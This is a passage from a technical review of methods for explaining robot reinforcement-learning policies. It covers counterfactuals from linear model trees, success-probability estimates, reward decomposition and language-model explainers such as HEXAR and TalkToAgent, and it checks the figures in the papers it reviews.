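However, meeting a deadline depends on the slowest case, and the paper gives no maximum time. If 240 of the 250 states took 0.1 seconds and the other ten took 2.85 seconds, the average would still be 0.21 seconds. The slow states might also be the ones where an operator most needs an explanation, since a complicated part of the harbour has more leaves close together.

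The smaller tree also took almost six times as long as the larger one, although the pendulum has only three inputs and one output. Gjærum and colleagues don't explain this result, which is more surprising because they report that ranking the leaves takes the most time. The tree's shape may be the cause. The ranking procedure, as printed, goes through a whole subtree again each time it moves up a level, so a lopsided tree with long branches needs far more steps than a balanced one. Whatever the cause, developers can't estimate the time for another robot from the number of leaves alone.

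The test had no human participants, so the claim about human speed rests on general experience. It is surely correct for the docking ship. This version of the ship has eight inputs and five outputs, so the researchers found the counterfactual easier to present as a table than in words. An operator would need at least several seconds to read up to 13 changes and work out what they meant together. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that a suitable picture would be quicker to understand.

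A fast robot may also have left the state being explained by the time the explanation appears. A pendulum turning at 5 radians a second swings through about 60 degrees in 0.21 seconds, while a ship moving at half a metre per second travels less than 2 centimetres in 0.036 seconds. The docking result therefore supports the claim that the method can be used in real time better than the pendulum result does, even apart from the difference in computing time.

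The researchers propose ranking only a limited number of the closest leaves. Developers could also rank the leaves before the robot starts, because the order depends only on which leaf contains the current state. For the docking tree, this would take 312 lists of 312 leaves, or 97,344 entries, which is a small table for a modern computer. Each explanation would then need only the optimisation and one run of the network.

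Labaien Soto, Zugasti Uriguen and De Carlos Garcia (2023), in *Real-Time, Model-Agnostic and User-Driven Counterfactual Explanations Using Autoencoders*, also avoid solving an optimisation problem for every input, which they consider impractical when users need feedback in real time. Instead, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to produce the counterfactuals. This moves most of the computation to training, as FastSVERL does for attributions. The docking times show that optimisation can still be quick when a tree confines it to small regions.

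### Counterfactuals that cannot exist

A search for counterfactuals can produce impossible states, just as LIME and Kernel SHAP can. This happens easily with the pendulum, whose state consists of its angular velocity and the horizontal and vertical coordinates of its free end. The free end always lies on a circle whose radius is the pendulum's length, so any coordinates off that circle are impossible.

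Suppose the pendulum has length 1 and its free end is at (0.6, 0.8). The objective favors changing as few inputs as possible, so the program may change the first coordinate to 0.3 and keep the second at 0.8. The free end would be only about 0.85 from the pivot, which would require a shorter pendulum. If only the first coordinate changes, the only other possible position is the mirror image, (−0.6, 0.8). Favoring simple explanations therefore steers the search towards impossible states.

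The resulting statement is still true of the network, which would give the reported action for those numbers, but it describes nothing that could happen to the robot. An operator who tried to imagine the situation would have to invent another state that fits, and might draw the wrong conclusion from it. Gjærum and colleagues argue that an explanation of a real robot must make physical sense, though they also suggest studying whether impossible counterfactuals have any use. An impossible counterfactual might show a developer that the network treats two linked inputs as if they were separate.

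One remedy is to describe the state with inputs that can vary independently. For the pendulum, the researchers replaced the two coordinates with the angle and built a new tree. Every angle corresponds to a point on the circle, and they report that the new tree always gave possible counterfactuals. A program using this tree has to convert the angle back into coordinates before it queries the original network. It should also measure distances around the circle, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree count as 2 degrees apart rather than 358.

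The other remedy keeps the coordinates but adds their relationship to the optimisation as a constraint. For a pendulum of length L with its free end at (x, y), the constraint is

x² + y² = L²

(The preprint omits the square on L, which is correct only for a length of 1.) The search can then move both coordinates together along the circle. However, the constraint is curved, so methods for linear constraints no longer work, and the search may take longer.

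Both remedies are harder to apply to the ship. The distance to the nearest obstacle depends on the ship's position, its heading and the shape of the harbour, and no short formula gives that distance for every point. Gjærum and colleagues warn that developers may not know all the relevant dependencies of a complex robot. With a map of the harbour, though, a program could choose only the ship's position and heading and calculate the obstacle inputs from them. This would keep those inputs consistent, but it would mean giving up the simple search within one leaf.

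Even a physically possible state may be irrelevant if the robot could not have reached it in the time available. For example, a ship could be 25 metres from the wall at the same heading and speed, but perhaps not one second after it was 12 metres away. This matters a great deal to an operator who wants to know what to do next, but hardly at all to one who wants to understand the policy.

### Counterfactuals made of obstacles

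Robots with laser scanners have many more linked inputs than the ship. Remman and Lekkas studied a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, driving to a goal with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy receives 180 distance readings, one for every two degrees around the robot, and the direction and distance of the goal. It chooses a forward speed and a turning speed. One wall may account for dozens of neighbouring readings, so changing a few at random creates a scan that no real room could produce.

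Instead of changing the readings directly, Remman and Lekkas place imaginary circles and rectangles around the robot and calculate what the scanner would measure. Each obstacle needs only six numbers for its type, position, orientation and size. A genetic algorithm chooses these numbers. It starts with random sets of obstacles, keeps the ones that score best, and combines and alters them to create the next set. The score rewards actions within the user's range and is supposed to reward scans close to the real one. (As printed, the second part favours scans further from the real one, unless the developer gives it a negative weight.)

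The researchers offer two ways to combine an imaginary obstacle with the real scan. In the first, the scan records the distance to the imaginary obstacle or the real object, whichever is nearer, as if somebody had put the obstacle in the room. In the second, the obstacle replaces the real reading even if a real object stands in front of it, so the search can also remove real objects from view. The second gives the search more freedom, but the first produces a scene that people can reproduce.

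In one comparison, the robot had walls on both sides and the goal straight ahead, and the policy drove it forward at 96 per cent of its top speed. The researchers asked what would make the robot reverse with almost no turning. DiCE, a general method for finding several different counterfactuals, returned a noisy scan that didn't resemble a room, even after they adjusted its settings. Their method returned a realistic arrangement of obstacles. They also tested counterfactuals in a real room by placing cardboard boxes where the program had put its obstacles.

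This lets a person act on the explanation. When a robot reports that it would continue if a box were gone, a coworker can move the box, so the explanation also serves as a useful request. Gjærum and colleagues hold that actionable explanations don't apply to robots because changing the state makes no sense. That seems right only where people can't change the state, as when an operator can't move a quay.

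The search is poorly suited to urgent questions, though, because it can run for 100 generations of 100 candidates. One explanation may need up to about 10,000 simulated scans and as many runs of the policy. If each scan and run together took a millisecond, the search would last about ten seconds. It can stop earlier if the score stops improving, but developers still have to plan for the longest case. Remman and Lekkas present the method mainly as a tool for understanding, debugging and improving a controller, and a ten-second wait would be acceptable for those uses.

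Counterfactuals can also show a developer how stable a policy is. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that if a slight change in the state produces a very different action, the policy may be unstable there or the situation may be especially complex. Remman and Lekkas describe earlier work that applies the same idea to a controller guided by images. The more an image must change before the controller's output changes significantly, the more robust the controller probably is.

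### Models of cause and effect

A causal model represents a system as a set of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a function that calculates each variable from its causes. To work out what would have happened if a variable had been different, a program sets it to the new value, removes the arrows leading into it, and recalculates everything that depends on it. Changing a ship's position in such a model would also change its distance from the wall, whereas a linear model tree allows either to change without the other.

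A causal model can still produce impossible states. In a causal model of the pendulum, the angle determines both coordinates, so changing the angle moves the free end along the circle. But if the program forces only the horizontal coordinate to a new value, it cuts that coordinate's link to the angle and produces the same impossible pendulum as before. Developers therefore have to specify which variables the search may change.

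*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) applies causal models to robots controlled by behaviour trees, which combine named actions and conditions into a plan. The robot stores snapshots of the tree and the state while it runs. A program builds a causal model from the tree's structure and the developer's knowledge of the task. To answer "Why A and not B?", the program searches for changes that would have led to B.

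In their example, a robot that gives people memory exercises ends one after a wrong answer, and a caregiver asks why it didn't repeat the sequence instead. The explanation is that the robot ended the exercise because the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. The stored snapshots also allow questions about earlier states, so the caregiver could then ask what happened before the wrong answer.

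Defining a different action is mostly straightforward here, because ending a task and repeating a sequence are separate named actions. The method also assumes that the model's functions are deterministic, because the search runs them repeatedly and must get the same output each time. This is a strong assumption for a robot whose grip sometimes slips. In an earlier system, Love and colleagues built a small causal graph of an interaction between people and a robot and systematically changed the graph's variables. They have also tried this approach in the field.

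Searching a causal model can become slow as the number of variables grows. If a model has nine variables with ten possible values each, there are 81 ways to change one variable, 2,916 ways to change two and 61,236 ways to change three. Stopping at the first acceptable answer with one or two changes would save time and keep the explanation short.

According to *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro explained failures with a causal model that they learned from simulated tasks and transferred to real robots. Their program compares the failed state with the closest state in which the task would have succeeded. The difference between the two states suggests what to change, which helps a coworker who has to fix the problem.

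The same review places Gjærum's method on the highest of three levels of causal reasoning, which concerns what would have happened under other circumstances. For a single action, this is fair, because running the network on another state gives exactly the action it would have chosen there. But the method has no model of how the ship would have reached that state or what would have happened next, so an operator can't use it to find out whether starting the turn earlier would have avoided a second approach to the berth. The review itself notes that the method gives low-level answers and applies to similarly low-level controllers.

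### Changing the actions instead of the state

An operator or developer may be less interested in other states than in what the robot should have done in the same one. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, search for a sequence of actions that starts from the same state, earns more reward and stays as close as possible to the original. They measure the distance between two sequences by adding up

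|a − a′| / (|a| + δ)

over all the steps, where a is the original action, a′ is the alternative and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula measures changes relative to the size of the original action. With δ = 0.1, raising a thruster's force from 20 to 21 kilonewtons would count as about 0.05, but raising it from 0 to 1 would count as 10. Developers of a ship whose thrusters are often idle might prefer another measure.

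In an example from diabetes treatment, a controller chose insulin doses for an hour and earned a total reward of 12.8. The program found a similar sequence of doses with a reward of 13.7. The program can also require fixed doses in certain states, so that the alternative sequence follows a doctor's instructions.

Finding these alternatives requires training another policy with reinforcement learning, so the method can't explain a new manoeuvre while an operator waits. Once trained, the new policy can propose alternatives for situations it has not seen, but it needs a simulator to show how they would turn out. Dong, Zhang and Feng tested the method on a simulated moon lander with eight inputs and two continuous actions, which resembles the docking task in some ways. It found a better sequence in 81 per cent of test cases, compared with 61 per cent for running the original policy again. When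 the comparison also included the size of the changes, the new method did better in only 38 per cent of cases. That share rose to 94 per cent when both methods trained under three strengths of gravity. Each test set had only 12 cases, so these percentages are uncertain even though the researchers repeated the training seven times.

*Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) also develops semifactual explanations, which describe a change that would have made no difference. For the ship, an example might be that the bow thruster would still have pushed to port if the wall had been 15 metres away. This could reassure an operator who doubts the distance reading, because an error of 3 metres would not have reversed the decision. Gajcin evaluates explanations with measures designed for reinforcement learning and includes a user study.

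*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) states that researchers have so far applied counterfactuals in reinforcement learning only to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. The simulated harbour and the real TurtleBot3 are exceptions, although the TurtleBot3's test environment, a large room with a few cardboard boxes, is far simpler than a working port.

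## Explanations prepared during training: success probabilities and reward components

A linear model tree can show the operator of the docking ship which inputs account for a push to port, but not what the push is meant to achieve. A robot can explain the purpose of its actions if its developers make it record, during training, how often each action leads to the goal or what kinds of reward each action brings. It can answer quickly because it only has to look up or convert a few numbers.

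Most of these methods use action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return an agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. One common learning method, SARSA, adjusts the value after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, γ is the discount rate, and α is the learning rate, which sets how much one experience changes the estimate. The agent can then choose the action with the highest value. The value means little to an operator because it depends on the size of the rewards the designer chose.

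### Three ways to estimate the chance of success

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) replace the action value with the probability that an action leads to the goal. They estimate this probability in three ways.

The first method estimates the probability of success by counting. During each attempt, the robot lists every state it visits and the action it takes there. For each entry, it adds one to that state-action pair's total and, if the attempt reaches the goal, one to the pair's count of successes. The probability is the count of successes divided by the total. Cruz and colleagues state that the memory needed grows with the number of states and actions and with the length and number of attempts. However, their printed algorithm empties the list before each attempt, so two tables of counts and one attempt's list would be enough. Even these tables would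 be impractical for the docking ship. Dividing each of its eight continuous inputs into only ten bands gives 100 million states, and the ship would visit most of them too rarely for a reliable count.

A robot can also learn the probability alongside the action values, with a similar update:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

The flag φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The method uses no discount rate, because a success counts fully no matter how late it comes. It needs a second table the size of the first, which doubles the memory required. If the state is a camera image, developers must train a second neural network instead.

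The cheapest method converts the action value by a formula. If the robot's only reward is R at the goal, n discounts away, then Q ≈ Rγⁿ, so the distance n can be calculated from Q. Cruz and colleagues rescale this distance to obtain

P ≈ (1 − σ) × (½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1)

where σ is the chance that an action doesn't have its intended effect. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. The formula needs no extra memory or learning and works with any agent that learns action values, including one that uses images.

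Cruz and colleagues give no running times, but a table lookup, one network run or one logarithm per action takes far less computation than the thousands of policy runs that LIME or Kernel SHAP may need.

### A small grid example

In an invented example, a robot on a grid of three rows and four columns earns 1 for reaching a table and loses 1 for falling down a staircase. Either event ends the attempt. In one cell the robot can go left or right. The learning rate is 0.3, and actions always have their intended effect, so σ is 0.

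| Method | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 44 successes in 50 = 88% | 26 successes in 40 = 65% |
| Learning | 0.85 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.95 − 0.85) = 88% | 0.68 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.58 − 0.68) = 65% |
| Formula | ½ log₁₀(0.575) + 1 = 88% | ½ log₁₀(0.2) + 1 = 65% |

A sentence template can turn these numbers into an answer, such as "I went left because that gives an 88 per cent chance of reaching the table." If the person asks why the robot didn't go right, the robot can add that going right gives only a 65 per cent chance. The figures in the table were chosen to agree, but real estimates can differ considerably.

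### How closely the estimates agreed

Cruz and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated humanoid robot that had to find a table on a floor of six rooms. Two routes led to the table, and each of the four rooms along them had an exit that ended the attempt in failure. The robot could go left, go right or stay. The researchers trained 20 agents for 300 attempts, first with reliable actions and then with a 10 per cent chance that an action would not have its intended effect. They used the counted probability as the baseline, and also compared it with a copy of itself with random noise added.

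The estimates that needed fewer resources correlated strongly with the baseline in both versions, but less strongly when actions were unreliable. The noisy copy correlated much less. The mean squared errors for the three actions in the starting room were as follows.

| Estimate | Reliable actions | Unreliable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned probability | 0.0110 to 0.0178 | 0.0153 to 0.0171 |
| Formula | 0.0065 to 0.0095 | 0.0045 to 0.0068 |
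| Noisy copy of the baseline | 0.0187 to 0.0245 | 0.0166 to 0.0271 |

Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 7 to 10 percentage points for the formula and 10 to 13 for the learned probability. For one action in the unreliable version, the learned probability was slightly further from the baseline than the noisy copy was (0.0171 against 0.0166).

Cruz and colleagues chose the formula's shape to fit the results of the other two methods, so its better score is less impressive. The baseline also includes failures from early in training, so it can understate the trained robot's true chance of success. If a robot succeeds in 40 of its first 100 attempts and 195 of the next 200, the baseline is 78 per cent, although the robot's recent success rate is 97.5 per cent. Old failures lose their influence on the learned probability much faster. With a learning rate of 0.3, an outcome has less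 than 3 per cent of its original weight after ten more updates. Some of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from the baseline being out of date.

The estimates for a bad action are more worrying. In one room, when actions were unreliable, going left took the robot out through an exit at least 90 per cent of the time, so the true chance of success was at most 10 per cent. Counting gave 4.76 per cent, but the learned probability was 14.60 per cent and the formula gave 22.67 per cent, both too high. For the good action in the same room, the three figures were much closer (86.91, 93.75 and 85.93 per cent).

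In a second simulation, a robot arm sorted six objects onto two tables using camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. Cruz and colleagues used only the formula, which gave a 59 per cent chance of sorting every object if the arm began by grabbing one and 38 per cent if it began by moving left. They did not compare these figures with how often the arm succeeded.

They also rebuilt the six rooms for a real robot and showed one user explanations based on either action values or success probabilities. They reported no measured results from this proof of concept and left its effect on people to later user studies. One sentence from the demonstration gives a 95.8 per cent chance of success for an action value of 0.744, but the formula gives 93.6 per cent.

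### When the formula fails

The formula lowers the estimated probability of success for distance as well as for risk. Suppose a robot with a discount rate of 0.9 always reaches the table on its sixth action. Its action value is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, which the formula converts to 89 per cent even though the robot never fails. Another robot reaches the table on its next action 79.5 per cent of the time and otherwise falls down the stairs. Its action value is also 0.59 (0.795 − 0.205), so it gets the same 89 per cent. At the docking agent's discount rate of 0.99, a robot more than 458 steps from a single final reward would get a probability of zero, however reliably it reached the goal.

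The formula uses a logarithm, so it can't convert negative action values into success probabilities when the goal reward is positive. Cruz's slides, *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, include a grid example in which going down has an action value of −0.181 but a counted success probability of 73.6 per cent. Even with the simple rewards of the six-room task, an action with equal chances of immediate success and failure has a value of zero, which the formula can't convert either.

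Shaped rewards, which guide learning by rewarding progress towards a goal, cause further errors. The sorting arm earned 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, a total of 3, and the published probabilities fit the formula with R = 3. If a perfect arm sorted an object every three steps, its first action would have a value of about 1.12, which the formula converts to a success probability of only 79 per cent. An arm that sorted two objects at the same pace and then stopped would have a value of about 0.56, ignoring the small penalty for taking too long. The formula would give it a 64 per cent chance of completing the task, although it would never do so.

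Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, tried to repair the formula for a simulated drone that searched a 40-metre square for a mailbox. The drone gained 1 point for moving closer to the mailbox, lost 1 for moving further away, gained 100 for finding it, and lost 100 for trying to leave the square or running out of time. Because some action values were negative, the researchers rescaled the values before applying the formula, so that the lowest value observed for each state became nearly zero and the highest nearly R.

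Near one corner, the repaired formula gave a 97 per cent chance of success for moving left and 88 per cent for moving right. But rescaling discards information about whether the drone can do the task at all. If a drone never finds the mailbox and its action values in some state range from −60 to −40, the action valued at −40 still gets almost 100 per cent. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may give high chances of success for an agent that has not learned the task.

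In a task without an end, it is unclear what counts as success. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (Ayala, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) applied the formula to the video game Space Invaders, with R as the largest reward available in one step. The estimated probabilities of success for all the actions were between 67.8 and 68.8 per cent, too close to explain why the agent preferred one. These figures fit R = 30, the reward for an alien in the top row. But a bonus ship is worth 200, and with R = 200 the formula would give about 27 per cent.

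Errors in estimated action values distort the success probability most when the values are low, because the logarithm is steep there. With R = 1, overestimating a value of 0.8 as 0.9 raises the probability from 95 to 98 per cent, while overestimating 0.1 as 0.2 raises it from 50 to 65 per cent. The bad action in the six-room task had an average value of 0.1202, which the formula converts to 48.6 per cent. The published figure is 22.67 per cent, presumably because it averages separate results for 20 agents, some of which were zero, so a single robot could report a probability far from the average.

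The formula also always ranks actions in the same order as their values, so if the robot picks a bad action because it has overestimated that action's value, the formula will give that action the highest probability. If an operator relies on this probability, learning it separately seems worth the extra network, provided that developers check the learned probabilities against real attempts.

### Separate values for each kind of reward

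A probability of success does not show what the robot gives up by choosing one action over another. Reward decomposition can show this if the reward is a sum of meaningful parts, as it is for the docking ship. The agent learns one action value per part, and these add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₘ(s, a)

To explain a choice, the robot subtracts the rejected action's value from the chosen action's value for each reward component. In an invented example, pushing the bow to port scores 12 higher than leaving the thruster idle for avoiding obstacles and 3 higher for heading, but 4 lower for progress towards the berth and 1 lower for closeness to it. The operator can see that the push keeps the ship clear of the wall but slows its progress.

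Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues also shorten such lists in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. Their program adds up the advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages. In the ship's case, the disadvantages total 5, so the advantage of 12 for obstacles is enough and the display can leave out heading. The shorter list suits an operator with only a few seconds to read.

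The parts must learn about the same future. In the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues, each part updates its value as

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a⁺)]

where a⁺ is the action with the highest total value in the next state. They prove that, when the values fit in a table, every part converges to its correct value under standard conditions.

An older method calculates the value of each part of the reward as if the robot will next do whatever is best for that part alone. In a test on a grid with gold and treasure, an agent trained this way stood below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. It valued this move as if it could still collect both the gold and the treasure later, and preferred it to reaching the treasure, which would have ended the attempt.

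Separate values can also reveal that a robot is pursuing something other than its official goal. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that rewards added to guide learning, such as those for low velocity and closeness to the pad, governed almost every decision. The penalty for crashing had hardly any influence, even near the ground. A developer would want to know this, but an operator might find it confusing. The docking ship's progress reward has a similar role to the lander's added rewards.

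*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a simulated robot arm that picked up coloured cubes and a simulated drone that looked for landing sites. Each action was a whole movement, such as picking up the object at a certain point in the image, rather than a motor command, so people could ask about choices they recognised.

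The simplest explanation names the reward component with the highest value for the chosen action, which can be misleading. In one example, the chosen point on a blue cube scored 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, so the explanation would name colour. But another candidate point on a blue cube scored 0.577 for colour and 0.426 for shape, so the chosen point was slightly worse for colour and was selected because of its shape score. Comparing the two actions avoids this mistake.

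### What decomposition adds to training

Developers have to split the reward into parts before training and have the agent learn a separate value for each. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show how to do this for robots with continuous actions. They start from soft actor-critic, in which one network, the policy, chooses actions and others estimate their values. They give each value network one output per reward part, update each output with its own reward, and add the outputs when improving the policy.

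This simple version performed significantly worse than ordinary soft actor-critic across eight simulated tasks. Two changes corrected the problem. Soft actor-critic uses the lower of two value estimates to avoid optimism, so the first change was to take all the parts from whichever network had the lower total. The second was a training method that reduces conflicts between the parts. The corrected version slightly outperformed ordinary soft actor-critic on average, though its scores varied more.

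Other researchers also found little or no loss from decomposing the reward. Lu and colleagues' robot arm chose correctly 90.93 per cent of the time with decomposition and 87.64 per cent without it. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports comparable learning with and without decomposition in simulated highway driving. All these results come from simulations, and Lu and colleagues don't report how long it takes to produce an explanation.

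MacGlashan and colleagues also measure each part's influence by how much the preferred action would change without it. A part with a large value has no influence if that value is the same for every action. For example, a high value for eventually reaching the berth doesn't explain why the ship pushes one way if it would reach the berth whichever way it pushed.

A robot trained with soft actor-critic can steer without its value networks, so developers have to keep them on board just for explanations. In the methods of Juozapaitis and Lu, the robot chooses its action directly from the values. With soft actor-critic, the policy network may sometimes pick an action that has a lower value than another. The display should then show this mismatch rather than a made-up reason.

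### Why a finished policy needs further learning

The finished docking policy contains neither success probabilities nor separate reward values. It was trained with proximal policy optimization, which normally estimates the value of states rather than of individual actions, so the formula would have no action values to convert.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove a related limit for agents that learn action values. In their example, an agent can take an upper or a lower path, and both end with a reward of 2. The starting point has a value of 2 either way, so that value doesn't show which path the agent expects to take. They therefore have the agent learn a map of expected future states alongside the action values. If the map and the action values are stored in tables and both start at zero, multiplying the map by the rewards gives exactly the action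 values. With neural networks, the match may not be exact. The map also needs far more memory than the action values. The six-room task has 18 combinations of state and action, so a full map would have 324 entries (18 × 18).

Despite the proof, developers can still study a finished policy in a simulator. They could run the docking network thousands of times and train new networks to predict success and each part of the reward, without changing how the ship steers. But this requires more training, and it shows what the policy achieves rather than what the agent expected during training. Yau and colleagues found that these can differ. A blackjack agent trained on too little data overestimated its risk of losing if it took another card, so it stopped too early.

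Developers can also retrain the agent itself. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* describes retraining Atari agents to predict when each future reward will arrive, with minimal impact on performance. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) explains single actions by the sequence of outcomes expected to follow. For the ship, such a sequence could show that a push to port begins a turn that ends beside the quay. Saulières counts 16 works that explain actions through expected states and 10 that use expected rewards.

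All these estimates depend on where the robot learned. A robot with an 88 per cent chance of success in a simulator may succeed much less often in a real harbour with wind and current, so developers need to check the estimate against real attempts before an operator relies on it.

### Policies that people can read

Training can also produce a policy that serves as its own explanation. For example, if a short rule calculated the force of the ship's bow thruster from the distance to the wall, the same calculation would explain the force, and almost all of the explanation delay would be the time needed to present it. The docking trees are fast enough for this but too large to understand as a whole.

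In earlier work, Verma and colleagues trained policies written as short programs. Cruz and colleagues note that this approach needs symbolic inputs, such as named quantities, and can't represent policies that choose actions at random. Hein and colleagues instead used a search modelled on evolution to find policies in the form of equations. Schroeter and colleagues consider these equations hard for most people to read.

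A readable rule also leaves out the purpose of an action. An operator who knows that the thruster pushes harder near a wall still can't tell whether the ship will reach its berth. Cruz concludes in his slides that robots need to combine explanations based on state features with ones based on goals. For the ship, this could mean showing the rule for the current push next to a separately learned probability of docking.

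## Turning robot data into spoken or written explanations

During a manoeuvre, the operator of the docking ship can make little use of an attribution of 0.6 or a list of four reward values, so a program has to select the numbers relevant to the operator's question and put them into a sentence. It can use wording that developers prepared in advance, or a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write a reply piece by piece.

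### From the record to the sentence

Suppose the bow swings to port and the operator asks, "Why did it do that?" The program then works through four steps:

1. It detects that somebody needs an explanation. Here the operator asks, but a robot can also start by itself, for example after an action that the user would not expect.
2. It chooses which part of the robot to explain. The policy may have ordered the turn, but a stuck thruster could also have caused it.
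3. It retrieves the evidence, such as the stored state and action, and runs any tool it needs, such as the linear model tree.
4. It words the answer.

A mistake in an early step makes the later ones wrong too. If the robot veered because a thruster was stuck, explaining its policy gives the wrong answer, however well the explanation is worded. The program also has to find the record of the moment the operator is asking about. If the robot acts 20 times a second and the question takes two seconds to ask, the newest record is at least 40 actions too late.

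### Fixed templates and language models

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "Turning to [side] because [reason]". The program takes the side from the thruster command. For the reason, it finds the input with the largest attribution and looks up the matching phrase in a list, such as "the wall is close" for "distance to nearest obstacle". Filling the gaps takes far less than a millisecond. With two sides and eight inputs, the template can produce only 16 sentences, so developers can read them all before the ship sails.

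The operator can't use that template to find out whether the ship would still turn at half the speed. A template can also give a wrong explanation when its data are wrong or its list of reasons is incomplete. For example, the template above would name one of the eight inputs as the cause even if the real cause was a stuck thruster.

A language model can answer questions its developers did not foresee, combine several records and adapt its wording to the listener. But it writes what is likely given the text it receives, and a likely reason may not be the actual one. Ships near a wall usually turn because of it, so a language model that receives only the ship's position and command would probably give the wall as the reason, even if the policy was responding to the heading error. The operator could not tell from the wording that the explanation was wrong.

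*A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) traces how robots moved from fixed sentence structures to language models that read their logs. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes several such systems. REFLECT (2023) turned the robot's plan, camera images and sound into a summary of events, then asked a language model why a task had failed. RACCOON (2025) first picked out the relevant parts of the robot but still used one language model to explain all of them.

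### HEXAR's specialised explainers

HEXAR gives each part of a robot its own explainer, and a selector chooses which one should answer. Love and colleagues built it for a TIAGo, a mobile robot that helped people in a studio apartment, and used five explainers that worked in different ways. The robot's task planner turned each request into a sequence of skills, such as driving to the kitchen and asking somebody for help.

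| Part of the robot | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan and the status of each skill |
| Navigation | A language model reads filtered logs, with examples of known problems |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model finds a counterfactual, and a language model rewords it |
| Speaking | A template reports one fault, running out of time during a long sentence |
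| Recommending a pizza | LIME finds the ingredient that mattered most |

The selector first checks the latest plan. If a skill failed or the plan was invalid, it calls the explainer for that part. Otherwise, it uses a language model to match the question to an explainer. It also gives the explainer the task, the status of each skill and the period to examine, so the explainer doesn't have to search the whole record.

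Love and colleagues compared HEXAR with two alternatives. One gave all the logs and settings to a single language model. The other ran all five explainers and had a language model merge their answers. They created 20 situations, such as an obstacle in the robot's way or a person who refused to help, and recorded each with three different requests. They asked three questions about each recording, from "What happened?" to more specific ones, which gave 180 explanations per system. All three systems used the same language model, Phi-4, on a consumer graphics card.

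| Result | HEXAR | Single language model | All explainers, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the cause with nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Mean run time | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The merged system had the same explainers as HEXAR and usually found the cause, but it added false statements more than four times as often. In one case, the robot couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger. Both systems reported this, but the merged system also said that the robot's plan had been wrong, which was untrue. The task planner's explainer often reported faults in sound plans when the problem was elsewhere. Leaving out irrelevant explainers therefore improved accuracy as well as speed.

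The selector chose correctly in 179 of the 180 cases. In the other case, the planner had left out a trip to the living room, but the selector called the navigation explainer. This mistake was fairly harmless because the explainer returned a message that it did not have enough information, which is more useful to an operator than an invented reason.

HEXAR's run times appear to vary widely. The paper labels its measures of spread as variances, but the ones for its percentages match standard deviations. If the same is true of the run times, their standard deviation was 1.66 seconds, nearly as large as their mean, so some answers probably took several seconds. The paper doesn't report a maximum run time.

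Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which system had produced each one, and they disagreed on only about 1 per cent. The researchers also caused most of the faults deliberately, and the navigation explainer had examples of the problems that could appear in its logs, so HEXAR might do worse with an unexpected fault. None of the five parts was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The selector's first rule depends on named skills that report failure, and the docking policy has no such skills.

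### TalkToAgent's questions about a learned policy

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to explain a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In the simulation, the policy sets the voltages of two pumps every 20 seconds to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at the right level. Each pump affects several tanks, so the reasons for a command are hard to see, much as with the ship's coupled thrusters.

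Five instances of the language model GPT-4.1 each handle a different task. The coordinator reads the question and calls a suitable explanation tool. It calls a version of SHAP for "Which input mattered most?", a tool that splits the expected reward into parts for "What is the agent trying to achieve?", and a tool that simulates an alternative for "What if?" The explainer then describes the resulting charts in words. The other three instances write, evaluate and debug code for questions that need it, such as what would have happened if a simple on-off controller had run the pumps.

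The coordinator chose the right kind of tool for 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions when its instructions included a few examples, and for 96.6 per cent without them. It also filled in the tool's settings correctly every time. These figures show that the system interprets questions well, but they don't measure whether its answers are true. Kim and colleagues assessed the answers only by discussing examples.

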